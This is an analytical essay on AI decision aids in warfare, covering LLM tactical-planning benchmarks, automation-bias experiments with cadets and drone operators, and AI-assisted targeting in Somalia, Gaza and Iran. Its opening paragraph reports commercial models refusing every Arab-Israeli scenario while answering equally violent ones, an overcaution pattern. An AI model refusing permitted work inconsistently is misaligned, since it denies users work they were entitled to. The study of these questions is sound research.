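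The pattern of refusals in WARBENCH is also hard to justify. The three commercial models refused every scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet states, although those scenarios were just as violent. Company policy on sensitive topics probably explains this better than any moral difference between the cases.

Li and colleagues also removed sentences from the scenarios or replaced facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They scored the quality of each plan from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. It scored 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the facts. These scores cover tactical matters such as timing and choice of targets, so they are only indirect evidence about moral judgement.

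The models planned worse with most of the facts missing, as anyone would. More worryingly, they seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other, and when details about terrain and civilians were missing, they often fell back on comparing troop numbers. An aid that behaved like this would not have helped Ray Ramos's platoon in Khowst, which needed a warning that the reports might be wrong.

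Time limits were a further problem for the small models. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, to represent a computer in the field, with a limit of 5 seconds. At full precision, the models took about 27 to 31 seconds on average and almost never met the limit. Compressing them cut the average to between 17 and 20 seconds, but Llama 3.2 3B's rate of lawful recommendations fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Reasoning step by step before answering raised the rate by an average of 3.8 percentage points among the five models that could do it, but this takes time, and the officer at the base has only 7 seconds. Missile defence software answers much faster because it does not have to write sentences.

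### The same verdict for different reasons

Suppose a decision aid advises against attacking a lorry with a red cross on its side. A good officer would agree, because there are probably wounded people inside. If the software has only learned to avoid red crosses, it will give the same advice here but approve an attack on wounded soldiers in an unmarked lorry. It will also advise against attacking any ammunition lorry that the enemy paints with a red cross.

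*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) looked for differences of this kind by recording both verdicts and the moral principles behind them. Three people judged each case, and in some cases they could choose several principles. The models could reach the same verdict as the human majority on different moral grounds. Different grounds are not always worse, since two good judges may also disagree about why an act is wrong. But a test that counts only matching verdicts can't show whether a verdict rests on sound grounds or on a shortcut.

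Zhu and Lazar mention researchers who argue that current tests show moral performance but do not establish moral competence. Part of that worry is testable, because a system that judges for the wrong reasons will eventually give the wrong verdict if testers vary the cases enough. The rest is not testable, because someone who thinks a killer must understand what a death means will not accept any number of correct verdicts as proof of that understanding.

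### Copying a trusted medic

People with good judgement sometimes disagree, which leaves a machine with no single answer to match. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment for such decisions (DARPA, 2022). It aimed to match software to particular people whom others trust. The first phase concerned battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first.

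The software company Kitware built one of the systems. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that a language model rates how strongly each option reflects certain attributes, and the system then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option closest to a chosen person's profile. One attribute is "affiliation focus", the tendency to put patients from one's own unit first. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) sets out the method, in which each attribute in a profile has a value from 0 to 1.

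In an invented example, a medic has an affiliation focus of 0.2. The language model rates "treat our own soldier first" at 0.9 and "treat the stranger first" at 0.1. These ratings are 0.7 and 0.1 away from the medic's profile, so the system chooses the closer option and treats the stranger first. For a medic with a profile of 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the system treats the soldier first. The language model has to interpret the options well enough to rate them, but the medic's profile determines how much loyalty should count.

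McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The adjusted systems matched their human targets better than unadjusted ones on all four attributes tested. Participants also trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own, though the correlation was weak (about 0.22, or roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust). When they had to delegate to either an adjusted or an unadjusted system, they chose the adjusted one 85 per cent of the time. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on triage, reports the same link.

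The 85 per cent figure comes from a comparison of two machines, so it does not show that medics would rather delegate to a machine than to a colleague. A trusted system can also be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another, so a system that copied a medic who favoured his own unit could be copying a breach of the law. The programme is good evidence that software can reproduce a person's triage priorities, but people still have to decide whose priorities it should copy.

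The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. According to Kitware, its goal is to delegate decisions with no human supervising them. Neither phase has tested decisions to kill.

### The developers' own statements

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops show. Amodei did not rule them out permanently, and said they might prove critical to national defence.

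Anthropic knows its models well and was risking a valuable customer, so the statement deserves some weight. But it gives no error rates, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. It is also about frontier models like Anthropic's own, and many autonomous weapons use much simpler software.

Other developers have mostly described what customers may do with their models rather than what the models can do. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons as a forbidden use. The contract, however, bars the models from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the US directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, this clause may rule out little. OpenAI's stronger safeguard is that it supplies its models only through the cloud, so a drone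 that has lost its link could not use them.

According to The Next Web, Google's contract says its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, objecting that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language.

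### A fair test

A convincing test would give officers and machines the same cases, in the form they would see in operation. For air defence, that means radar tracks and identification signals, because a written summary would skip the step that failed in the Patriot shootdowns. The testers would write new cases and keep them secret, so no model could have seen them in training.

Testers know the answers to factual questions, such as whether the object was a missile, but not to questions of proportionality, so for those they need a fair way to use human opinion. Suppose ten officers judge every case. The testers compare each officer with the majority of the other nine, then compare the machine with the same majorities. If officers match their colleagues 85 per cent of the time, a machine that does so too is about as close to the common view as they are. It can still be wrong, so a panel of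 lawyers and experienced commanders should examine the cases where the machine and the majority disagree.

Some cases should come in pairs that differ by a single fact. The verdict should change if that fact matters, such as whether a lorry carries wounded people, but not if it is irrelevant, such as the region or an emotional message from headquarters. These pairs would expose many of the shortcuts that matching verdicts can hide.

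A hostile team should also have weeks to practise against the machine, as an enemy would, perhaps by flying a drone at an airliner's speed and height with a civilian code. Another team should have the same chance to fool the officers. Everyone would work to the real time limit, with the machine running on the computer the base would have. The testers would count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately, because a system that always held fire would never hit a friendly jet but would miss every threat. They should also test officers using the machine as an aid.

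To distinguish a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time from officers who are right 90 per cent of the time, the testers would need about 430 independent cases for each, by the usual statistical standards. Li and colleagues' comparison with human experts used 27 cases. The result would hold only for the version tested, so the testers would have to repeat the test if the developer retrained the model or the army compressed it to fit a smaller computer.

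## Whether people under time pressure judge or merely approve

Even if an army requires an officer to approve a machine's recommendations, an officer who approves all of them leaves the decision to the machine. Researchers can test for this by giving people the same evidence with different advice. People whose answer changes whenever the advice does are only approving it, while those who accept correct advice more often than incorrect advice are using the evidence and, to that extent, judging.

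Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a crew to act on a wrong classification, as the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 did, or to miss a real threat because no alarm sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement, as when an officer sees a good aid fail once and ignores it from then on.

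### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and with some features partly or fully hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing. They also randomized whether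 the advice was right.

To measure automation bias, they used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of easy rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong (model-adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
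| Did not switch after correct AI advice (share of easy rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent seem low partly because they appear to cover every easy round with AI advice. In about half of those rounds the advice was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only rounds with wrong advice, which makes them about twice as high. They come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of AI and trust in it. Even these figures include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who gave it up must have been higher.

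Kahn and colleagues call the 45 per cent in the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The data support this only weakly. Civilians played 3,510 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of all rounds, so roughly 1,580 easy rounds would have included AI advice. The study's total is 1,592, which seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

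The gap in automation bias is more solid, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions helped, but they don't claim to have shown it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The average civilian's practice score was barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which was a good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, which makes it less likely that skill explains the whole gap.

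The difference in dates may also matter, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues think the comparison still holds because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. They are right about recognition, but deciding how far to trust an AI adviser may well depend on experience with AI. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the test, and those who did received a tiny amount of course credit whether or not their answers were right. The cadets did not have to explain their wrong answers, which harmed nobody.

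### Simulated decisions to kill

Other experiments have found people much more willing to defer to AI. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students and then 423 online participants play the operator of an armed drone. Participants first saw pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike, and most took the task seriously.

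In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but its opinions were not based on the pictures. It disagreed with the participant at random in half the rounds.

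When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. Their decisions about whether to fire went against their first identification about as often, at 62 and 67 per cent. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed anything. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 per cent in rounds where the robot disagreed. The online participants' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. In both experiments, people who had first seen civilians were somewhat less willing to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies.

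These results look like mere approval, but changing one's answer could be reasonable given what participants believed. Suppose a student is right 72 per cent of the time and assumes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, independently. If they disagree, one of them is wrong:

- the student is right and the robot wrong: 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144
- the robot is right and the student wrong: 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224

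The robot is then right with a probability of 0.224 ÷ (0.144 + 0.224), or about 61 per cent, so the student should switch. The online participants' mistake was to think that the robot was good at the task. They rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and they had little chance to find out otherwise because nobody told them which answers had been right. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have disagreed with the student in four or five of the 12 rounds, and this one disagreed in six, a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

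Australian officer cadets reacted quite differently to a simulated aid. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The stranger might be carrying a rifle, or only a camera or phone, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as Holbrook and colleagues found.

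Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and think this may have led the cadets to ignore them. The warning can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's participants were also told that the robot was fallible. A more likely reason is that the cadets could see what the stranger was carrying. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second. People deferred to the machine more often when its advice was harder to check. The tasks and participants differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible reading of the three experiments.

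If this is correct, the air defence officer at the base is in the worst position. The officer sees only a symbol and a recommendation on the screen, and so is more like Holbrook's participants than like the cadets who watched a man with a rifle.

### Advice about values

All these tasks had a correct answer, but *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a question without one. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a realistic command simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to the reverse.

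The assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The robot was about as persuasive as the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

A cadet might have changed answers twice because each piece of advice contained a good reason. But if officers' views on how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' can change this easily, whoever writes the software's recommendations has a large influence on those views. The study had no group that answered the question three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

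In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Belgian researchers gave cadets playing drone operators either an aggressive or a conservative AI adviser. Here too, the advice affected whether the cadets attacked in the morally difficult cases. An army could therefore change how its officers apply proportionality by adjusting how aggressive the adviser is, without issuing an order.

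### What a shorter time limit changes

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. The clearest experiment comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit.

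The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate for an incorrect one from the AI. This did not happen more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate.

Psychologists often measure such movement by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

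If an officer estimates that there are 10 civilians in a building, the software estimates 4 and the officer settles on 7, the officer has given the software's estimate a weight of (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the software, and 1 means the officer adopted its figure. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, and in one study family doctors gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54. An equal compromise is sensible if the software is about as accurate as the officer and makes different mistakes. But if there are 10 civilians in the building, the compromise leaves three of them out of the judgement about proportionality, and the officer may not feel that the software decided anything.

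In two experiments with other tasks, people performed worse under time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people searched X-rays of luggage and did worse with 4.5 seconds than with 9, with or without an aid. In the other, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and caught fewer of the software's mistakes with 12 seconds than with 25. The luggage experiment shows that hurried people make more mistakes, but not that they trust machines more. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case in which time pressure reduced reliance.

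*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about military cadets and officers, comes closest to the situation at the base. Participants had varying amounts of time to decide whether to bomb a position, and an AI sometimes gave them obviously wrong advice. They made wrong and morally questionable choices more often when the AI recommended them. Time pressure did not increase this effect, which surprised the researchers.

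In these experiments, wrong advice misled people whether or not they were in a hurry. Giving the officer 42 seconds instead of 7 may not help much if the screen still shows nothing to check. More time is useful when the officer can use it to verify the advice, such as by calling another radar station or looking at the unprocessed radar picture.

### Whose decision it feels like

People who receive a machine's advice tend to say they feel less responsible for the decision. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével et al., 2023) reports a pilot study in which 31 Belgian cadets decided whether to attack an enemy position close to allied troops. Five allies would die if the cadets held fire, while attacking put up to 30 at risk. The cadets made one block of decisions with only a basic display, one in which software also showed the risk to allies, and one in which it recommended whether to attack.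 After each block, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. The average fell from 84 with the basic display to 72 with the risk estimate and 59 with the recommendation, although the drop from 72 to 59 was not statistically significant.

The later experiment on time limits found smaller differences. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the same academy had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide on a drone strike. They rated their responsibility at an average of 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. The average was 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. The scale spans 200 points, so we can't infer much about how anyone will behave from a gap of two or three points.

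Ratings also reflect what people think they ought to say, so the pilot study included an indirect measure of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the one who causes something. The measure relies on intentional binding, the tendency for the gap between an action and its result to seem shorter when people act deliberately than when they are passive. The cadets pressed a key, heard a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimated the gap. The amount of help from the software made no detectable difference to their estimates.

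The indirect measure has produced conflicting results. In the pilot, the estimates suggested a weaker sense of agency in morally difficult cases than in easy ones, but the same group's 2025 study of aggressive and conservative advisers found a stronger one. Until researchers can explain the difference, the ratings are the better evidence, though they measure how people describe their responsibility, not how much they have.

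People who feel less responsible do not necessarily make worse decisions. In the pilot, cadets who received recommendations chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often than those who saw only the risk estimate (96 per cent versus 93 per cent), because the software recommended that option. But people who feel less responsible may also check the software's advice less carefully and miss its mistakes. *Split-Second Decisions* offers some reassurance, since participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI's advice was mistaken.

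### Fewer options, less responsibility

An interface can also influence people by limiting what they can choose. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they watched for ten seconds, then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It left the right action available in every emergency except the last, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their responsibility for that crash from 1 to 7.

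Participants with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, among whom there was no detectable difference. They were also the only group to prevent more crashes, since all they had to do was accept the option. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer in a design that works better when the human has no real choice.

In the last emergency, no choice could have saved the drone, but participants did not know this, and those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Having options can evidently make people feel responsible even when none of the options would help. A designer could exploit this by adding such options to make an operator feel responsible and appear to blame in an inquiry. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and think that they should not count as human oversight. Participants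 rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of all decisions, and in only about 3 per cent when they had a single option, so providing a "reject" button does not mean that people will use it.

Only the participants themselves rated how responsible they were, so the study can't show whether an officer with one button is less to blame. The officer probably is less to blame under the usual conditions of control and knowledge, unless refusing would also have been a reasonable choice.

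### What helps people catch a machine's mistakes

Making officers more suspicious is not automatically an improvement. Suppose a decision aid is wrong in 5 of 100 cases. An officer who approves everything makes 5 mistakes. A more sceptical officer catches 3 of the 5 but also overrules the aid in 4 of the 95 cases where it was right, and so makes 6 mistakes. In general, a person in the loop reduces the number of mistakes only if:

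aid's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − aid's error rate) × share of correct advice overruled

The more accurate the aid, the harder it is for an officer to improve on its decisions. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, an officer who catches that error but overrules 2 of the 99 correct recommendations makes two errors where the aid alone would have made one. An army might accept this if the aid's errors would shoot down friendly jets and the officer's errors only delay a shot, but not if each delay lets a missile through.

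Accurate aids also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In both Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. An operator who has seen a system be right 500 times in a row may be much less prepared for its next mistake than the participants were. Fear of killing someone could make a real officer more careful or use up the attention needed to check the aid. None of these studies shows which, because none put people in danger or under a comparable strain.

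Several measures have some evidence behind them, mostly from outside the military:

- **Practice with failures.** In a 2008 experiment, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues let some trainees experience an aid's failures while learning to run a simulated life-support system. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard that it could fail. This fits the uneven effect of warnings in the drone and video experiments.
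- **Accountability for accuracy.** In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Expecting to justify other things, such as a quick response, did not help in the same way.
- **Thinking before seeing the advice.** Holbrook and colleagues recommend designs that make people deliberate first, or that show advice only on request. Such designs reduced overtrust in an experiment about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer is evidently not enough if people have no way to defend it.
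- **Information about testing.** West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly gone through extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. This is a sensible habit, but the "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more often right, so the habit did not show its value there. It will help only if an army's labels are honest.

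Experience probably helps as well. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach's study relied less on the AI, though experience wasn't randomly assigned, and relying less helps only when the advice is bad. Explanations don't always help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, while designs that led people to verify the advice independently worked best.

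Most of these measures need time during the decision, which the officer at the base does not have. Training with failures does not, because it takes place beforehand, and neither does a better screen. The screen could show the object's height, speed and transponder reply next to the recommendation, as the inquiry into the Vincennes disaster proposed for altitude, so that a trained officer could spot a mismatch at a glance. The army would have to test this with its own officers under the real time limit, since three more numbers could slow them down.

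Safeguards against automation bias will not help if personnel are ordered to defer to the algorithm. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who approves every "probable missile" classification under such an order is not showing automation bias, because the commander who wrote the order had already decided that approval would be automatic.

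## AI-assisted targeting in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

In Somalia, Gaza and Iran, people formally approved attacks that software had helped, or may have helped, to select. Few of the targets required as quick a decision as the missile approaching the officer's base, since buildings don't move and a man at home will often still be there in an hour. When reviewers had little time, it was usually because their commanders wanted many strikes quickly. The armies keep most of the relevant records secret, so these wars test the main positions much less precisely than an experiment would.

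### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of drone video. Google was an early partner, but Democracy Now! reports that the company pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work. Palantir then took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the project. One is computer vision, in which contractors train algorithms on drone footage and other images to pick out vehicles and people in new video. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining the data on one screen.

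A target passes through roughly five steps:

1. **Collection.** Satellites, drones and radars send in data, along with intercepted communications.
2. **Detection.** Software marks objects in the data and classifies them, for example as a truck or a missile launcher.
3. **Nomination.** An analyst or the software puts a location forward as a possible target, together with what the military's databases already hold about it.
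4. **Planning.** The system recommends a weapon and assembles a "strike package", which sets out what will hit the target and how.
5. **Approval.** A commander, or someone acting for the commander, approves or rejects the attack.

Air Force Times describes most of this sequence. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that planners can click, drag and drop to do work that used to take hours or days.

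US doctrine puts two human reviews between a target's nomination and its approval. Intelligence analysts "vet" the target by checking the facts in its file. Staff officers, with legal advice, then "validate" it by checking that an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. Both reviews depend on the file. If the file describes a building as a barracks and nobody looks for newer evidence, people can review the target carefully at every stage and still approve an attack on a building that isn't a barracks.

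Planners can also skip the second step for fixed sites. Analysts may have entered a naval base in the database years before anyone installed Maven, so AI did not necessarily find the target of an attack planned in Maven.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's algorithms reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars, in partnership with The Intercept, published Shabibi's analysis comparing the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

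Airwars relies on news media, US military statements, human rights groups and Somali social media. Its sources often disagree about how many people died, so Airwars records both a minimum and a maximum. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
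| Minimum civilian deaths per strike (by division) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The added strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 14% (about 9 of 64) to about 20% (just over 30 of 153), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

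Other things besides Maven also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces had mostly been limited to targeting suspected al-Shabaab members who threatened the United States. Under the new directive, they could kill anyone they judged to be a member. They no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths.

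The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so researchers could partly separate their effects by looking at those nine months alone. It would be better to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

The death counts are uncertain too. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported Airwars' estimate that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed since 2007, while the US military admitted to two. The new analysis counts at least 104 in just four of those years. Either Airwars has found more deaths since 2020 or the new analysis includes strikes that the earlier count left out. The military had also claimed only 245 of the 329 likely US airstrikes counted in *Back Again*, a 2023 paper that used Airwars' data.

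Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, and it means it is too early to credit Maven with saving civilians in Somalia. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The data do not show that Maven made individual strikes worse. But Maven's builders wanted to find more targets faster, and even a more accurate system can kill more civilians if its users attack more often.

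A strike in Syria illustrates the difference between detecting a vehicle and judging whether to attack it. In October 2019 US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

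Manson writes that early Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, but in this case the vehicle detected was real. Someone still had to decide whether the men inside were a threat. If Barakat's account is right, the commander misread the situation, which is the mistake that defenders of human judgement expect from machines.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Two of the six said that in the first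 weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The officers were anonymous and the army has not published its records, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because officers could have spent only 20 seconds on the independent examination that the rules required.

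According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have had no real link to a militant group. If the sample was 300 people, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000. Checking a suspect's sex would catch very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men.

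By the officers' accounts, much of the blame lies with the thresholds their commanders accepted. The number of suspects depended on how high a score someone needed to count as a militant, and one officer said that on days with too few targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 men score above 90 and 95 per cent of them are fighters, while another 10,000 score between 80 and 90 and 70 per cent are fighters. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80, with no change to the software, doubles the list but raises the number of men wrongly on it from 500 to 3,500.

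The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The order resembles the importance rating in Arkin's ethical governor because senior people decided beforehand how many deaths would be acceptable, and officers applied that limit to each strike.

The number of suspects did not make a 20-second review unavoidable either. At 20 minutes each, 37,000 reviews would take about 12,300 hours, which fifty analysts working eight hours a day could finish in 31 days. Twenty minutes might still not be enough to establish who someone was. But if the officers' account is accurate, the army chose to give them only 20 seconds, and the commanders who set the thresholds and approved the brief checks are easier to hold responsible than the software or the officer at the screen.

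### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children, while Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 people killed.

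The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. It also had an outdoor play area, a website and active social media accounts.

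According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, a technology news outlet, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged this in 2019. The analyst did so in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the database from which the military develops its targets, which still listed the building as a naval facility. People reviewed the database entry several times, but nobody corrected it.

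The New York Times reported that the planners' imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the wall and separate entrances had already been there for three years. So the age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation. Planners could have noticed the change if they had compared the imagery with earlier images, or asked why a naval building had its own entrance from the street.

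### What the inquiries found

A preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault by 11 March, according to officials who spoke to the press. American leaders have said less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, told Congress in May that the damage "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

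A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that, in attacking the school, the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the mission thought American forces had aimed at the building, instead of hitting it by accident while attacking the base. This does not mean they knew it was a school. The mission called the failure to identify it "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that they had acted recklessly.

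"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission worked without American evidence because US officials did not answer its requests. But the same report also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, so the mission was not lenient towards Iran.

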